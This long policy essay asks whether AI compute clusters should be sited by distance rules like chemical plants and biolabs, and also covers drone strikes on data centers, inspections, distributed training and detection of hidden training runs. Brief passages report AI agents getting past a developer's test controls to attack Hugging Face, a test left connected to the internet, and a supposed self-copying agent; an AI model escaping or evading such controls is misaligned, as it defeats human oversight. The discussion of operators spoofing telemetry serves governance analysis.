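Some of the harm that people fear from frontier models would happen away from computers. One common worry is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts after finding that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", though this is not evidence of an attack.

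If an attack did happen, a person near the point of release would probably be in more danger than a person 20 miles downwind, much as with a reactor accident. Distance would offer less protection against a contagious disease, because people could spread it as they traveled.

That harm would be centered where the attacker released the agent. The attacker might have used a cluster in Texas, worked in a laboratory in Europe and released the agent in an Asian city. An emergency planning zone around the Texas cluster would then cover none of the victims. The zone would help its residents only if the attacker happened to choose a target near the cluster, and the cluster's presence would not make that choice more likely.

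An attack on industrial equipment would be similar. The espionage campaign's targets included chemical manufacturers. As far as Anthropic reported, the operators wanted information, but if a later attacker used a model to cause a chemical leak, the people in danger would be those living near the chemical plant, and the plant's own safety distances would apply.

### The size of the harm is disputed

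Some people doubt that AI models will ever do harm on the scale of a reactor accident, and the documented cases do not settle the matter. Those cases involved the loss of credentials, internal data and a good deal of staff time, and none of the reports describes a death or an injury.

The companies draw different lessons from their incidents. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. It thinks people may then deliberately use them for attacks that are faster, larger and better coordinated than human attackers could manage. Anthropic describes its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, and says that Claude never copied itself out of the test or deliberately tried to escape. Both companies are judging their own products, and there has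 been little independent testing of OpenAI's forecast or Anthropic's more reassuring view.

The argument about distance does not depend on who is right about the size of the harms. If every person's expected harm were 1,000 times larger, the 300,000 neighbors in the example would still bear 1 in 20,000 of the total. Larger harms would strengthen the case for controlling what a cluster does, but they would not give its neighbors any more reason to want it moved. If the harms turn out to be small, there may be little need for a license.

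## How are laboratories and chemical plants sited when their hazards differ in reach?

A chlorine leak can kill people nearby, but the gas thins to harmless levels as it drifts. A contagious virus can cross a continent in a truckload of cattle. If distance rules suit local hazards, governments should rely on them for chemical plants and much less for laboratories that study contagious diseases. They mostly do, but the case of laboratories is less clear-cut, because even an outbreak that spreads across a country starts in one place, so a laboratory's location can still matter.

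### How far could a chlorine cloud travel?

The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) Risk Management Program covers US facilities that hold more than a threshold amount of certain toxic or flammable substances. Each company must calculate how far away its worst accident could injure people. EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009) gives a simple method for this calculation.

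The company starts with the largest quantity that a single vessel or pipe could release. For a toxic gas, it assumes that all of it escapes at ground level within 10 minutes, in stable air and a wind of 1.5 meters per second, much like the weather in the reactor siting calculation. It ignores the accident's cause and likelihood. It can count on a passive barrier, such as an enclosure around the tank, but not on a shutoff valve, which might fail to close. It then looks up how far the cloud would travel before it thinned enough that a short exposure was unlikely to cause serious injury. EPA calls this the distance to the endpoint.

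Suppose a water treatment plant has a tank holding 2,000 pounds of chlorine. Over 10 minutes, that is 200 pounds per minute. EPA's table gives a distance of 3.0 miles in open country and 1.3 miles in an area with many buildings or trees. The same table gives these distances for other tanks:

| Chlorine in the tank | Release rate | Distance in open country | Distance among buildings or trees |
|---|---|---|---|
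| 200 pounds | 20 pounds per minute | 1.0 miles | 0.4 miles |
| 2,000 pounds | 200 pounds per minute | 3.0 miles | 1.3 miles |
| 8,000 pounds | 800 pounds per minute | 5.9 miles | 2.7 miles |
| 20,000 pounds | 2,000 pounds per minute | 9.3 miles | 4.4 miles |
| 100,000 pounds | 10,000 pounds per minute | 20 miles | 9.9 miles |

In open country, the distance at which a chlorine leak could seriously injure people grows roughly with the square root of the quantity, so a company that stores a quarter as much chlorine roughly halves that distance. Other chemicals have a much shorter reach. If 50,000 pounds of propane leaked and exploded, the blast could partly demolish houses up to 0.3 miles away, while the same weight of chlorine could seriously injure people 14 miles away.

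These distances are rough. In one of EPA's worked examples, the tables give 2.9 miles, while two computer models give 1.3 and 1.0 miles. EPA calls its results very coarse beyond about 6 to 10 miles. If members of the public are within the worst-case distance, the company must also model a more likely accident, such as a split hose in ordinary weather. EPA urges communities not to base emergency plans on the worst case and considers the results for the more likely accident a better basis for planning.

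### What governments do with the distance

In the United States, the program uses the worst-case distance to help decide how much safety work a company must do, but not where it may build. If there are no homes or other public places within that distance, and the company meets some further conditions, it needs no more modeling. A company with a school within the distance must do more work but can still operate. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* says that over 175 million Americans live under the threat of a chemical disaster. The figure comes from a campaign group and depends on what counts as a threat, but it would be hard to reach if the law kept plants well away from homes.

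In February 2026 EPA proposed to undo much of a 2024 expansion of the program. None of the changes in the National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) would alter the distance calculation. One would end a duty for existing refineries and chemical plants to look for safer technology. This could affect neighbors more than a change in the formula, since a plant that switches to a less toxic chemical shrinks the circle an accident could affect. EPA argues that the older rules were working and cites a fall in reportable accidents from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*. EPA does not appear to have issued a final rule.

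European Union law uses distance more directly. *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called Seveso III after the Italian town affected by a chemical accident in 1976, requires member states to maintain "appropriate safety distances" between hazardous plants and homes, public buildings, recreational areas and, as far as possible, major transport routes. An existing plant may have to take extra technical measures instead, because it is hard to move.

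The distance requirement grew out of the 1984 disasters at Bhopal and Mexico City. In an earlier version of the directive, the European Union cited them as proof that putting homes close to hazardous plants is dangerous. European governments therefore wanted to control new housing around existing plants as well as the location of new plants. The NRC has much less influence over who moves in next to an operating reactor.

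Seveso III lets each country set its own safety distances. Guidance from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, describes three ways to do this. A country can use a standard table of distances, calculate the consequences of an assumed accident, or consider both the consequences and the likelihood of each accident. The 1962 reactor siting calculation used the second approach. All three work for chlorine because the gas becomes less dangerous as it spreads.

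### Why some dangerous laboratories are in cities

Scientists study the deadliest contagious pathogens in laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has one in Atlanta, and Boston University has one in Boston. Neither has anything like a reactor's low-population zone around it.

One reason to build a laboratory in a city is access to scientists and hospitals. The person most exposed to a pathogen is usually someone who works with it, and an infected worker needs specialist care quickly, so a remote site is less safe in this respect. *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*, the last chapter of a 2010 National Academies review of a planned laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, criticized the site on these grounds. It warned that the town's lack of isolation facilities and doctors experienced with such diseases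 could lead to deaths.

Distance also contains a contagious disease less effectively than a chemical leak, because a worker who becomes infected without noticing may carry the infection home, beyond any boundary a regulator could set around the laboratory.

Regulation therefore concentrates on keeping pathogens inside the building, by filtering its air and treating its waste, and on knowing who has them. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, which dates from a 2002 law, laboratories must register before they can hold certain pathogens and toxins, keep records of their stocks, and restrict access to people who have passed a government background check. A thief could grow more of a pathogen from a small sample, so a laboratory with excellent filters but careless record-keeping would still be dangerous.

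### Two estimates for a laboratory in Kansas

The Kansas laboratory is the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planned to replace an aging laboratory on Plum Island, New York. It would study foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, pigs and deer, along with animal diseases that can kill people. Congress withheld construction money until DHS had assessed the site's risks and the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body within the National Academies, had reviewed the assessment.

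The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) disagreed with DHS's description of the risk as extremely low, because DHS's own estimates implied a nearly 70% chance that the virus would escape and cause an infection outside the laboratory during the building's 50-year life. Such an escape would cause $9 billion to $50 billion in damage. The reviewers thought the real risk could be significantly higher, partly because DHS had left out the daily washing of the animal pens, which sprays infectious material into the air.

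DHS redid its assessment in 2012, covering 142 kinds of accident, and put the chance of a release over 50 years at 0.11%, or about 1 in 46,000 per year. If the risk is the same every year, the earlier figure of 70% over 50 years is about 1 in 42 per year, so the official estimate fell by a factor of about 1,100 in two years.

Some of the drop may have been real, because architects had completed much more of the design by then and the reviewers considered it sound. But the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) concluded that the new figure was too low. In at least one case, DHS had assumed with little justification that workers would make several times fewer errors than similarly skilled people in similar laboratories. It had also treated failures as independent. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent,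 the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. If one power cut would stop both, the chance could be close to 1 in 1,000.

Small errors in the inputs also multiplied. If a calculation multiplies four probabilities and each is 10 times too low, the result is 10,000 times too low. But not all errors made the laboratory look safer. DHS now considered earthquakes and tornadoes about 20 times more likely to cause a release than everyday operations. The National Research Council thought DHS had exaggerated both risks, partly by ignoring the strength of the building. DHS's first assessment had named human error as the most likely cause of a release, and the 2010 reviewers had agreed.

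The reviewers rejected the 2012 assessment as a basis for judging the site but offered no figure of their own. The government later built the laboratory in Manhattan. Both the 70% and the 0.11% are unreliable, and the gap between them shows how hard it is to estimate the chance of a rare escape from a building with few comparable predecessors.

### Where the outbreak starts

The chance of an escape depends mostly on the building and its staff and would be similar anywhere, but the consequences depend heavily on the site. The National Academies agreed with DHS that a long plume of airborne virus mattered less than the animals close by. A veterinary clinic was next to the site, and feedlots and cattle auctions were within a few miles, so traders could carry infected animals across the country before anyone noticed. Crowds at the university's nearby football stadium could also catch one of the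 other diseases and take it home.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a federal research center, had used a computer model to compare the candidate sites. LLNL (2008) assumed that the virus had already escaped and infected one animal on a random farm in or near the site's county. The table shows the results for five of the nine counties.

| Where the first animal was | Average animals infected | Median animals infected | Average indirect cost |
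|---|---|---|---|
| Riley County, Kansas (Manhattan) | 4,717 | 123 | $807 million |
| Granville County, North Carolina | 6,622 | 35 | $364 million |
| Madison County, Mississippi | 1,069 | 67 | $163 million |
| Bexar County, Texas | 247 | 30 | $720 million |
| Suffolk County, New York (Plum Island) | 123 | 5 | $14 million |

In the simulations, an outbreak starting in Kansas infected about 38 times as many animals on average as one starting near Plum Island, and cost nearly 60 times as much. Most of the outbreaks were small, and a few very large ones account for the high averages. In Kansas, the worst 5% infected more than 31,000 animals. Outbreaks starting in Texas infected few animals but had a high cost, presumably because the model stopped all livestock from leaving an affected state.

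The team had less than a day to produce its first answer and tried only one kind of introduction per site, so the exact figures deserve little weight. It also assumed officials would have all the staff and equipment they needed. But the difference between Kansas and Plum Island is large, and the obvious explanation is that Kansas has far more cattle.

A remote laboratory can therefore protect animals far away from it. Suppose an escaped virus has a 50% chance of reaching a first animal at a site among feedlots and a 5% chance on an island, and an outbreak infects 1,000 animals on average. The expected number of infections per escape is 500 for the first site and 50 for the second. Many of the animals spared might be hundreds of miles away, because the virus would have had to infect a herd near the laboratory before reaching them.

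So a laboratory is partly a local hazard. An escaped virus is more likely to infect a nearby herd than a distant one, but the risk may fall so slowly with distance that no practical zone would contain it. A regulator can reasonably consider where a laboratory is built while relying mainly on containment.

### Is an AI cluster more like a laboratory?

In some ways a frontier cluster is more like this laboratory than like a reactor. A thief could not make more reactor fuel from a stolen sample, but could grow more of a stolen virus or make thousands of copies of stolen model weights. Most of the harm from the virus or the weights could happen far from the building, after they have left it, so it makes sense for a regulator to pay close attention to what leaves and who can take it.

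The Kansas dispute is also a reason to be cautious about any precise figure for the chance that weights will escape. DHS had other high-containment laboratories to learn from, yet its two estimates differed enormously. Frontier clusters are newer, and Anthropic's account of its own incidents shows that a simple misunderstanding can leave a supposedly isolated test connected to the internet.

The comparison fails because the two dangers spread differently. Foot-and-mouth virus passes between animals through contact, contaminated clothing or the air, so an accidental outbreak usually starts close to the laboratory. Moving the laboratory away from cattle might therefore prevent the first infection. Model weights can go straight from a cluster to a computer on another continent. The office next door is no more likely to receive them than a distant one, and receiving them would not make anyone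 there ill. Moving the cluster away from other computers would therefore not remove a step that the spread depends on.

Model weights are also easier to copy than a virus. Every copy works as well as the original, while a virus sample can become inactive in transit and needs living cells to multiply.

Officials can also slow an animal outbreak by closing the auctions around an infected farm, tracing the animals it sold and slaughtering the herd. They could not contain a copied file this way, because it can reach a distant recipient without passing through nearby sites first.

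An AI agent that copied itself between computers would be more like an outbreak, but it would spread to any system it could break into, regardless of distance.

The two cases are much more alike when the hazard is theft. Someone who stole a virus from the Kansas laboratory could release it in any country, so cattle near the laboratory would be in no special danger. The DHS assessments excluded terrorism and other deliberate acts, so their site findings apply only to accidents. The stock records and background checks that laboratories use to prevent theft are more useful precedents for a cluster than siting rules, because a laboratory on an island would need them just as much.

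## What reasons remain for regulating where a compute cluster stands?

People living near a cluster may be in danger even if its AI model never harms them, because an enemy could bomb the building. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes building large AI data centers away from cities for this reason. Location also matters to governments because it determines which courts have power over the machines, whether guards can protect them, and whether inspectors can find them.

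### The proposal to avoid cities

Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it first might dominate its rivals or lose control of it, and either outcome would endanger them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states to sabotage any foreign project that seems close to succeeding. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

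The sabotage could escalate in stages. A state would first spy on the project, then secretly tamper with its training data or model weights. If that failed, it might openly attack the computers that run the cooling or the nearby power plants. Missiles would come later, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. But a government would find it very hard to rule out a missile attack. No current defense can protect a building above ground from hypersonic missiles, and a buried data center would take years longer to build and be difficult to cool.

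During the Cold War, the superpowers put missile silos far from major cities so that an attack on the silos would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same principle to large AI data centers.

Building a compute cluster away from cities protects people from weapons aimed at the cluster, whereas reactor siting rules protect them from what the plant releases.

### Attacks on data centers in 2026

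States have begun to attack data centers, though apparently not to stop a superintelligence. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), this was the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centers in a military operation.

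Iranian drone strikes disabled two of Amazon's three groups of data centers in the UAE and disrupted banks, payment firms and a delivery service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted US military workloads there, but no public evidence confirms this. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense institute RUSI, suggests Iran also wanted to hurt America's Gulf allies and use up their air defenses. US and Israeli forces may also have struck at least two data centers in Tehran, according to reports cited by SMEX, a digital rights group.

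Russia's attacks on Kyiv show the danger of having a data center in a city. On September 25 a drone hit a business center that housed a data center owned by the telecom company Datagroup. The strike killed four people, three of whom were found in a parking lot outside, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). Russia said the data center had processed intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. Two days later, two strikes on a Kyiv data center injured three people, including two children, according to NV's *Russia strikes facility twice, injuring 3 including 2 children* (2026).

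Ukraine's October strikes on three data centers of the Russian technology company Yandex came closer to an attack on AI development. Mint's *Decoded* (2026) reports that the sites housed supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia would struggle to replace, but describes the strikes as retaliation for Russia's attacks. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) cites the drones' manufacturer as saying that the drones disabled several modules at Yandex's largest data center. That site's design capacity is 63 megawatts, about a sixteenth of the demand of xAI's Colossus 2. Iran has also threatened a much more advanced AI site, the Stargate data center in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and Nvidia back.

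These attacks show that states strike data centers in wartime and that the strikes kill bystanders, which supports part of the argument for building clusters away from cities. The other part, that a state would bomb a rival's cluster in peacetime because of the model being trained there, is still a prediction.

### How far away would be far enough?

An explosion is a local hazard, so a regulator could calculate a distance for it. The EPA's guidance for chemical plants includes a formula for how far away a blast could partly demolish houses. The distance in meters is 17 times the cube root of the explosive's weight, in kilograms of TNT. For a drone with a 50-kilogram warhead, about what an Iranian Shahed 136 carries:

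distance = 17 × ∛50 = about 63 meters

A 500-kilogram warhead would do the same damage out to about 135 meters, and a 100-kiloton nuclear weapon out to about 8 kilometers. A few hundred meters of empty land would greatly reduce the danger from an accurate conventional strike, though debris can injure people farther away and a weapon can miss its target. The case for a remote site depends on expecting inaccurate weapons, repeated attacks or a nuclear war.

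### Would a remote site be safer overall?

Siting a cluster far from people protects them in an attack, but it may also make an attack more likely. Just Security's legal analysis *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that the law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An attacker could therefore more easily justify bombing a cluster in the desert. Hendrycks and colleagues could accept this, since their scheme works only if states can credibly threaten each other's projects. But a government may be less willing to make its own most valuable computers easier to attack.

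Data centers are also easy targets from the air, partly because many of these huge buildings are in remote areas, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, the Ukrainian version of a *Scientific American* article.

The published replies to *Superintelligence Strategy* are mostly about whether the standoff would work. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, by the blogger thezvi, accepts the premise that imminent superintelligence would threaten the power of everyone not developing it. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, objects that states may be unable to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence, and so might bomb a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that rival states would probably threaten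 sabotage anyway, so the sensible course is to make the standoff more stable.

Hatz describes another way to discourage attacks, proposed by Baum and colleagues, in which states would threaten to retaliate if essential AI infrastructure were attacked. If the threat worked, it would protect a cluster's neighbors wherever the cluster stood.

The law of war provides a firmer basis for keeping some data centers away from people. UNIDIR notes that governments must take all feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. Article 58 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. The United States has not ratified the protocol.

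A data center becomes a military objective because of how armed forces use it. According to Just Security, current or planned military use can count, but having trained a military model in the past is not enough. The duty could therefore apply to a small data center that analyzes drone footage but not to a far larger cluster that trains a frontier model for civilian use.

### Whose courts can reach the machines?

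Moving a cluster across a national border can matter more to a regulator than moving it hundreds of miles within the country. If a company moves its cluster from Texas to Ohio, a federal agency could still send inspectors and ask a US court to enforce its orders. If the company moves it just across the border into Mexico, American inspectors would need Mexico's permission to enter.

A single workload can involve several countries. Just Security describes reports that an Israeli military intelligence unit stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. Dutch authorities had jurisdiction over the building, American authorities over the company and Israeli authorities over the user. Microsoft cut off the unit's access in 2025, and Just Security mentions no legal requirement that it do so.

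The United States already requires cloud companies working for its military to keep government data inside the country, unless they store it on military premises or an official authorizes an exception. An AI license could similarly require a frontier cluster to be in the country that issues the license or in one that admits the issuing country's inspectors.

A rule requiring companies to build clusters domestically would give a regulator authority over the machines, but a copy of the weights could still leave the country. The rule would also be costly for companies that want cheap power abroad, and other governments may demand clusters on their own soil to gain the same authority.

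### Guards, fences and backup sites

Land around a cluster can help guards protect it. A fence some distance from the building gives them time to stop an intruder and keeps a vehicle bomb away from the walls. The distance needed depends on the intruder's tools and on how fast the guards can respond.

Ordinary security measures do little against an attack from the air. Amazon's guards, fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders, not missiles, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Operators can put shields around generators and ventilation equipment, and nets or screens overhead to hinder aerial reconnaissance. But Stokel-Walker notes that aviation law usually forbids them to jam or shoot down a drone without official permission, so they would need the government's help to stop one.

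For customers, the distance between data centers can matter more than the distance from a data center to the nearest house. Amazon keeps the separate groups of data centers in each region within 60 miles of one another, close enough for one enemy to attack several in a day. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only at two of the damaged facilities. By contrast, when a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data center of the hosting company MiroHost, only about one customer in 20 suffered, because the company had reserved computers in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

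A regulator could therefore reasonably require essential services to have distant backups, though each backup of a frontier model's weights is another copy to guard.

### Inspections under an international agreement

Inspectors need to know where a cluster is. If states agreed to limit AI training, each would want to check that the others were complying. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. With inspections, a state could avoid attacking a data center that only served ordinary consumers.

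The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work toward superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to keep it in a facility that the government has declared and that an international body can monitor.

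This threshold is far below the size of a frontier cluster. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling equipment, so 16 of them need about 22 kilowatts, as much as 18 average American homes. A satellite can find a 1,000-megawatt campus but not a rack of computers in an office basement, so inspectors would need chip sales records, tips and the right to search suspicious buildings.

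The agreement depends on knowing where a cluster is, and its distance from the nearest town makes little difference. A declared cluster in central London would be easier to monitor than a secret one in the Arctic.

### When one training run uses several sites

An inspector who visits one building may see only part of a training run. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network between AI data centers in Atlanta and Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles apart, so that chips in both places could work on the same model. It planned to connect hundreds of thousands of chips this way.

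In 2024 the company Prime Intellect had already trained a model over greater distances, though on a much smaller scale. The model, INTELLECT-1, has 10 billion parameters (individual weights) and was trained on up to 112 H100 chips across three continents. According to the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar and colleagues, 2024), the chips spent 96% of their time computing when they were all in the United States and 83% when they were spread around the world.

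Computers training one model normally have to exchange updates after every step. In Prime Intellect's system, each group of chips trained its own copy of the model for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, before the groups averaged their changes. The system also compressed each number it sent to a quarter of its usual size. Together, this cut traffic by a factor of 400.

Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/170 of the 10^25 at which ControlAI would require a license. Its chips were in servers of eight. One server would be below Scher and colleagues' 16-chip threshold, but the whole system was seven times the threshold. Their agreement would count chips together if they are networked to run workloads jointly, even in different buildings. That rule would cover these servers, but inspectors would still have to find them.

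### How far can training spread?

The slow connections between sites become a bigger problem as models grow. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and two sites exchange 2 bytes per parameter after every training step. That is 16 trillion bits, which would take 160 seconds to send at 100 billion bits per second. If each step took 10 seconds to compute, the chips would be idle 94% of the time.

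Now suppose the sites exchange updates every 100 steps and compress each parameter to 1 byte. They would compute for 1,000 seconds and then wait 80, so the chips would be idle only 7% of the time. But the sites' copies of the model diverge while they train separately, and averaging them can produce a worse model. This problem usually grows with the number of sites and the time between exchanges.

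Memory is another limit. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so one copy of a trillion-parameter model takes up 16 trillion bytes. An H100 holds 80 billion, so each site would need at least 200. A 16-chip site could train a model of at most 80 billion parameters by this method. Engineers could divide one copy between sites, but the sites would then have to exchange data in the middle of every step. Better compression and chips with more memory will loosen both limits.

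For now, a company can divide a frontier training run among a few large sites much more easily than among thousands of tiny ones. The large sites are still visible, but a rule that applies to each site separately might not cover the run. If only sites above 500 megawatts needed a license, a company could link five 200-megawatt sites and train on 1,000 megawatts without a license. A regulator would have to count all the chips working on the same model, and would need other governments to cooperate if some of the chips were abroad.

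### Which location rules have a sound basis?

The best-supported rules would require a company to declare where its frontier clusters are and to keep them in places the regulator has authority to enter. These rules are useful even if no state ever attacks a data center, and they don't require clusters to be far from people.

There are also sound reasons to keep military data centers away from homes, particularly in a country at war or close to one. The case for moving every frontier cluster out of cities is weaker, because it depends on how likely an attack is and because a modest setback from homes would provide much of the same protection against a conventional strike.

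A more capable model may make an attack more likely, since a rival has more reason to fear it, but the model's capability does not affect the size of the explosion. Even if an attack became ten times as likely, the 63-meter distance for a 50-kilogram warhead would stay the same.

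## What would a license control if not distance?

Since distance does little to protect people from a frontier model, a license would need to set conditions on workloads and weights, and a regulator would need a way to check compliance. The company that supplies the computers already records much of the information needed to check workloads. Weights are harder to control because a thief can copy them without removing the original file.

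### What a compute provider can see

Compute providers are companies that supply computing power to AI developers. Amazon and Microsoft rent it to customers, while developers such as Meta mostly supply themselves. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed using providers as intermediaries for regulators, much as governments use banks to detect money laundering. A provider would help secure the computers, keep records, check what customers were doing and, if necessary, cut them off.

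Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and read companies' privacy policies to find out what they already collect. The table summarizes their findings.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, internet address | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
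| Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, settings | No | Providers normally cannot look |

Billing records are the most reliable evidence. A customer who rents 60,000 chips for 90 days uses about 130 million chip-hours, which cannot be mistaken for a small customer's usage. The customer's identity is less certain, because a company could rent through a front. But very few customers need a frontier cluster, so a provider could investigate each one, including the customer's ultimate owners.

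A provider could check only some license conditions, because it cannot normally see which model a customer is running, what data went into it, or whether it passed a safety test. For example, a 2023 US executive order set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A provider could have estimated the size of such a training run but could not have seen that the data were biological.

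Some newer chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can certify certain facts about a job while keeping the rest secret. A developer could use one to prove that it had run a required safety test. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested these methods for this purpose in a working data center.

### Telling training from serving

Training repeats the same step many times. The model makes a prediction, and the software works out how each weight should change to improve it, then changes the weights. Working out the changes takes about twice as many operations as making the prediction. When a company serves a finished model to users, the chips only make predictions.

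In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then exchange their results about once a second. Power demand drops during each exchange, so the building's demand rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Users' requests don't produce this rhythm because they arrive at irregular times. Network traffic is another clue that a facility is training a model, because the chips send a great deal of data to one another and very little to the internet.

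Three groups of researchers, each measuring at a different point, tested signs like these in 2026: Rahman and Tajdari in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*; Gargiulo and Kulp in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*; and Kimpson, Baker and Graham in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

| Test | What they measured | Evidence | Result |
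|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from sensors inside the chip, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip | Told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in a chip's power cable, 10 million times a second | 930 ordinary recordings from one Nvidia H200 | Separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power used by a whole facility | Simulated data | Detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with 1% false alarms |

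The chip's own sensors are cheap to use because they are already there, but the operator's software reads them, so a dishonest operator could report false values. Gargiulo and Kulp avoid this problem with a probe that an inspector would own and clamp around the cable, although somebody would have to install the probes and guard them against tampering.

A single meter on the building's power supply would be much easier to install, but the evidence for it is the weakest, because Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real facility. Their method detects a rhythm in the power draw, so it would also flag any other job with a similar rhythm. All three methods can do worse when an operator disguises training, though doing so generally makes the training slower or more expensive.

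Even a small error rate can overwhelm a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari's method misidentified about 3% of non-training jobs as training, so a provider that checked 10,000 such jobs would get about 300 false alarms. If the facility meter gave a false alarm on 1% of its five-minute observations, it would produce about three a day at a site that never trained anything. Kimpson and colleagues also combined a whole day's readings, which let them use a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

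Heim and colleagues would reduce the problem by having the provider check far fewer jobs. The provider would ignore customers without enough chips to train a frontier model, ask the rest what they were doing, and check their answers against the measurements. If the measurements were unclear, it would investigate before reporting anyone.

A limit on training would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because the power use of the internal test behind it would probably have resembled that of serving a model to users. A license condition restricting what a test can connect to would have been more relevant, although the agents got past OpenAI's own controls of that kind.

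### Has a training run passed 10^26 operations?

Many proposals and some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations. An operation is a single calculation, usually an addition or a multiplication. A provider can estimate the total for a training run with a simple formula:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job actually uses. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilization. These figures imply that each chip has a peak speed of about 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second:

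60,000 × (6.3 × 10^14) × 0.34 × 7,776,000 = about 1.0 × 10^26

The provider knows the number of chips and the rental period from its bills, but it may not know the utilization. Over 90 days, the chips would have performed 2.9 × 10^26 operations at full speed, but only about half the threshold at 17% utilization. The provider therefore cannot tell from the bill alone whether this customer crossed the threshold. It can rule out a customer who rented this cluster for less than about 31 days, the time needed to reach 10^26 operations at full speed.

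A license would also have to specify which peak speed to use, or companies with identical clusters could report different totals. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in a common 16-bit number format, and more with less precise numbers. With 10^15 in the formula, the same run would come to 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

Developers already use the formula. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's paper about its own models, applies it under European Union guidelines and calculates a figure for each stage of training. One stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and software rewards the better ones. The developer also counted the 32 chips that only scored answers during this stage.

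### Do compute thresholds pick out the dangerous models?

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if training an advanced model requires a large, monitored cluster and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Both conditions are in doubt.

Thresholds become outdated as developers learn to get more from the same amount of computing. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the training compute of some well-known models. The developers reported the figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama, and the research group Epoch AI estimated the other two.

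| Model | Training operations | Above the EU threshold (10^25)? | Above the California threshold (10^26)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

GPT-5 was one of the most capable models when OpenAI released it in August 2025, yet it was probably below the California threshold. The law could still apply to OpenAI because of another, larger model. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) argue that a compute threshold should not be an end in itself, and that lawmakers should provide a way to update it.

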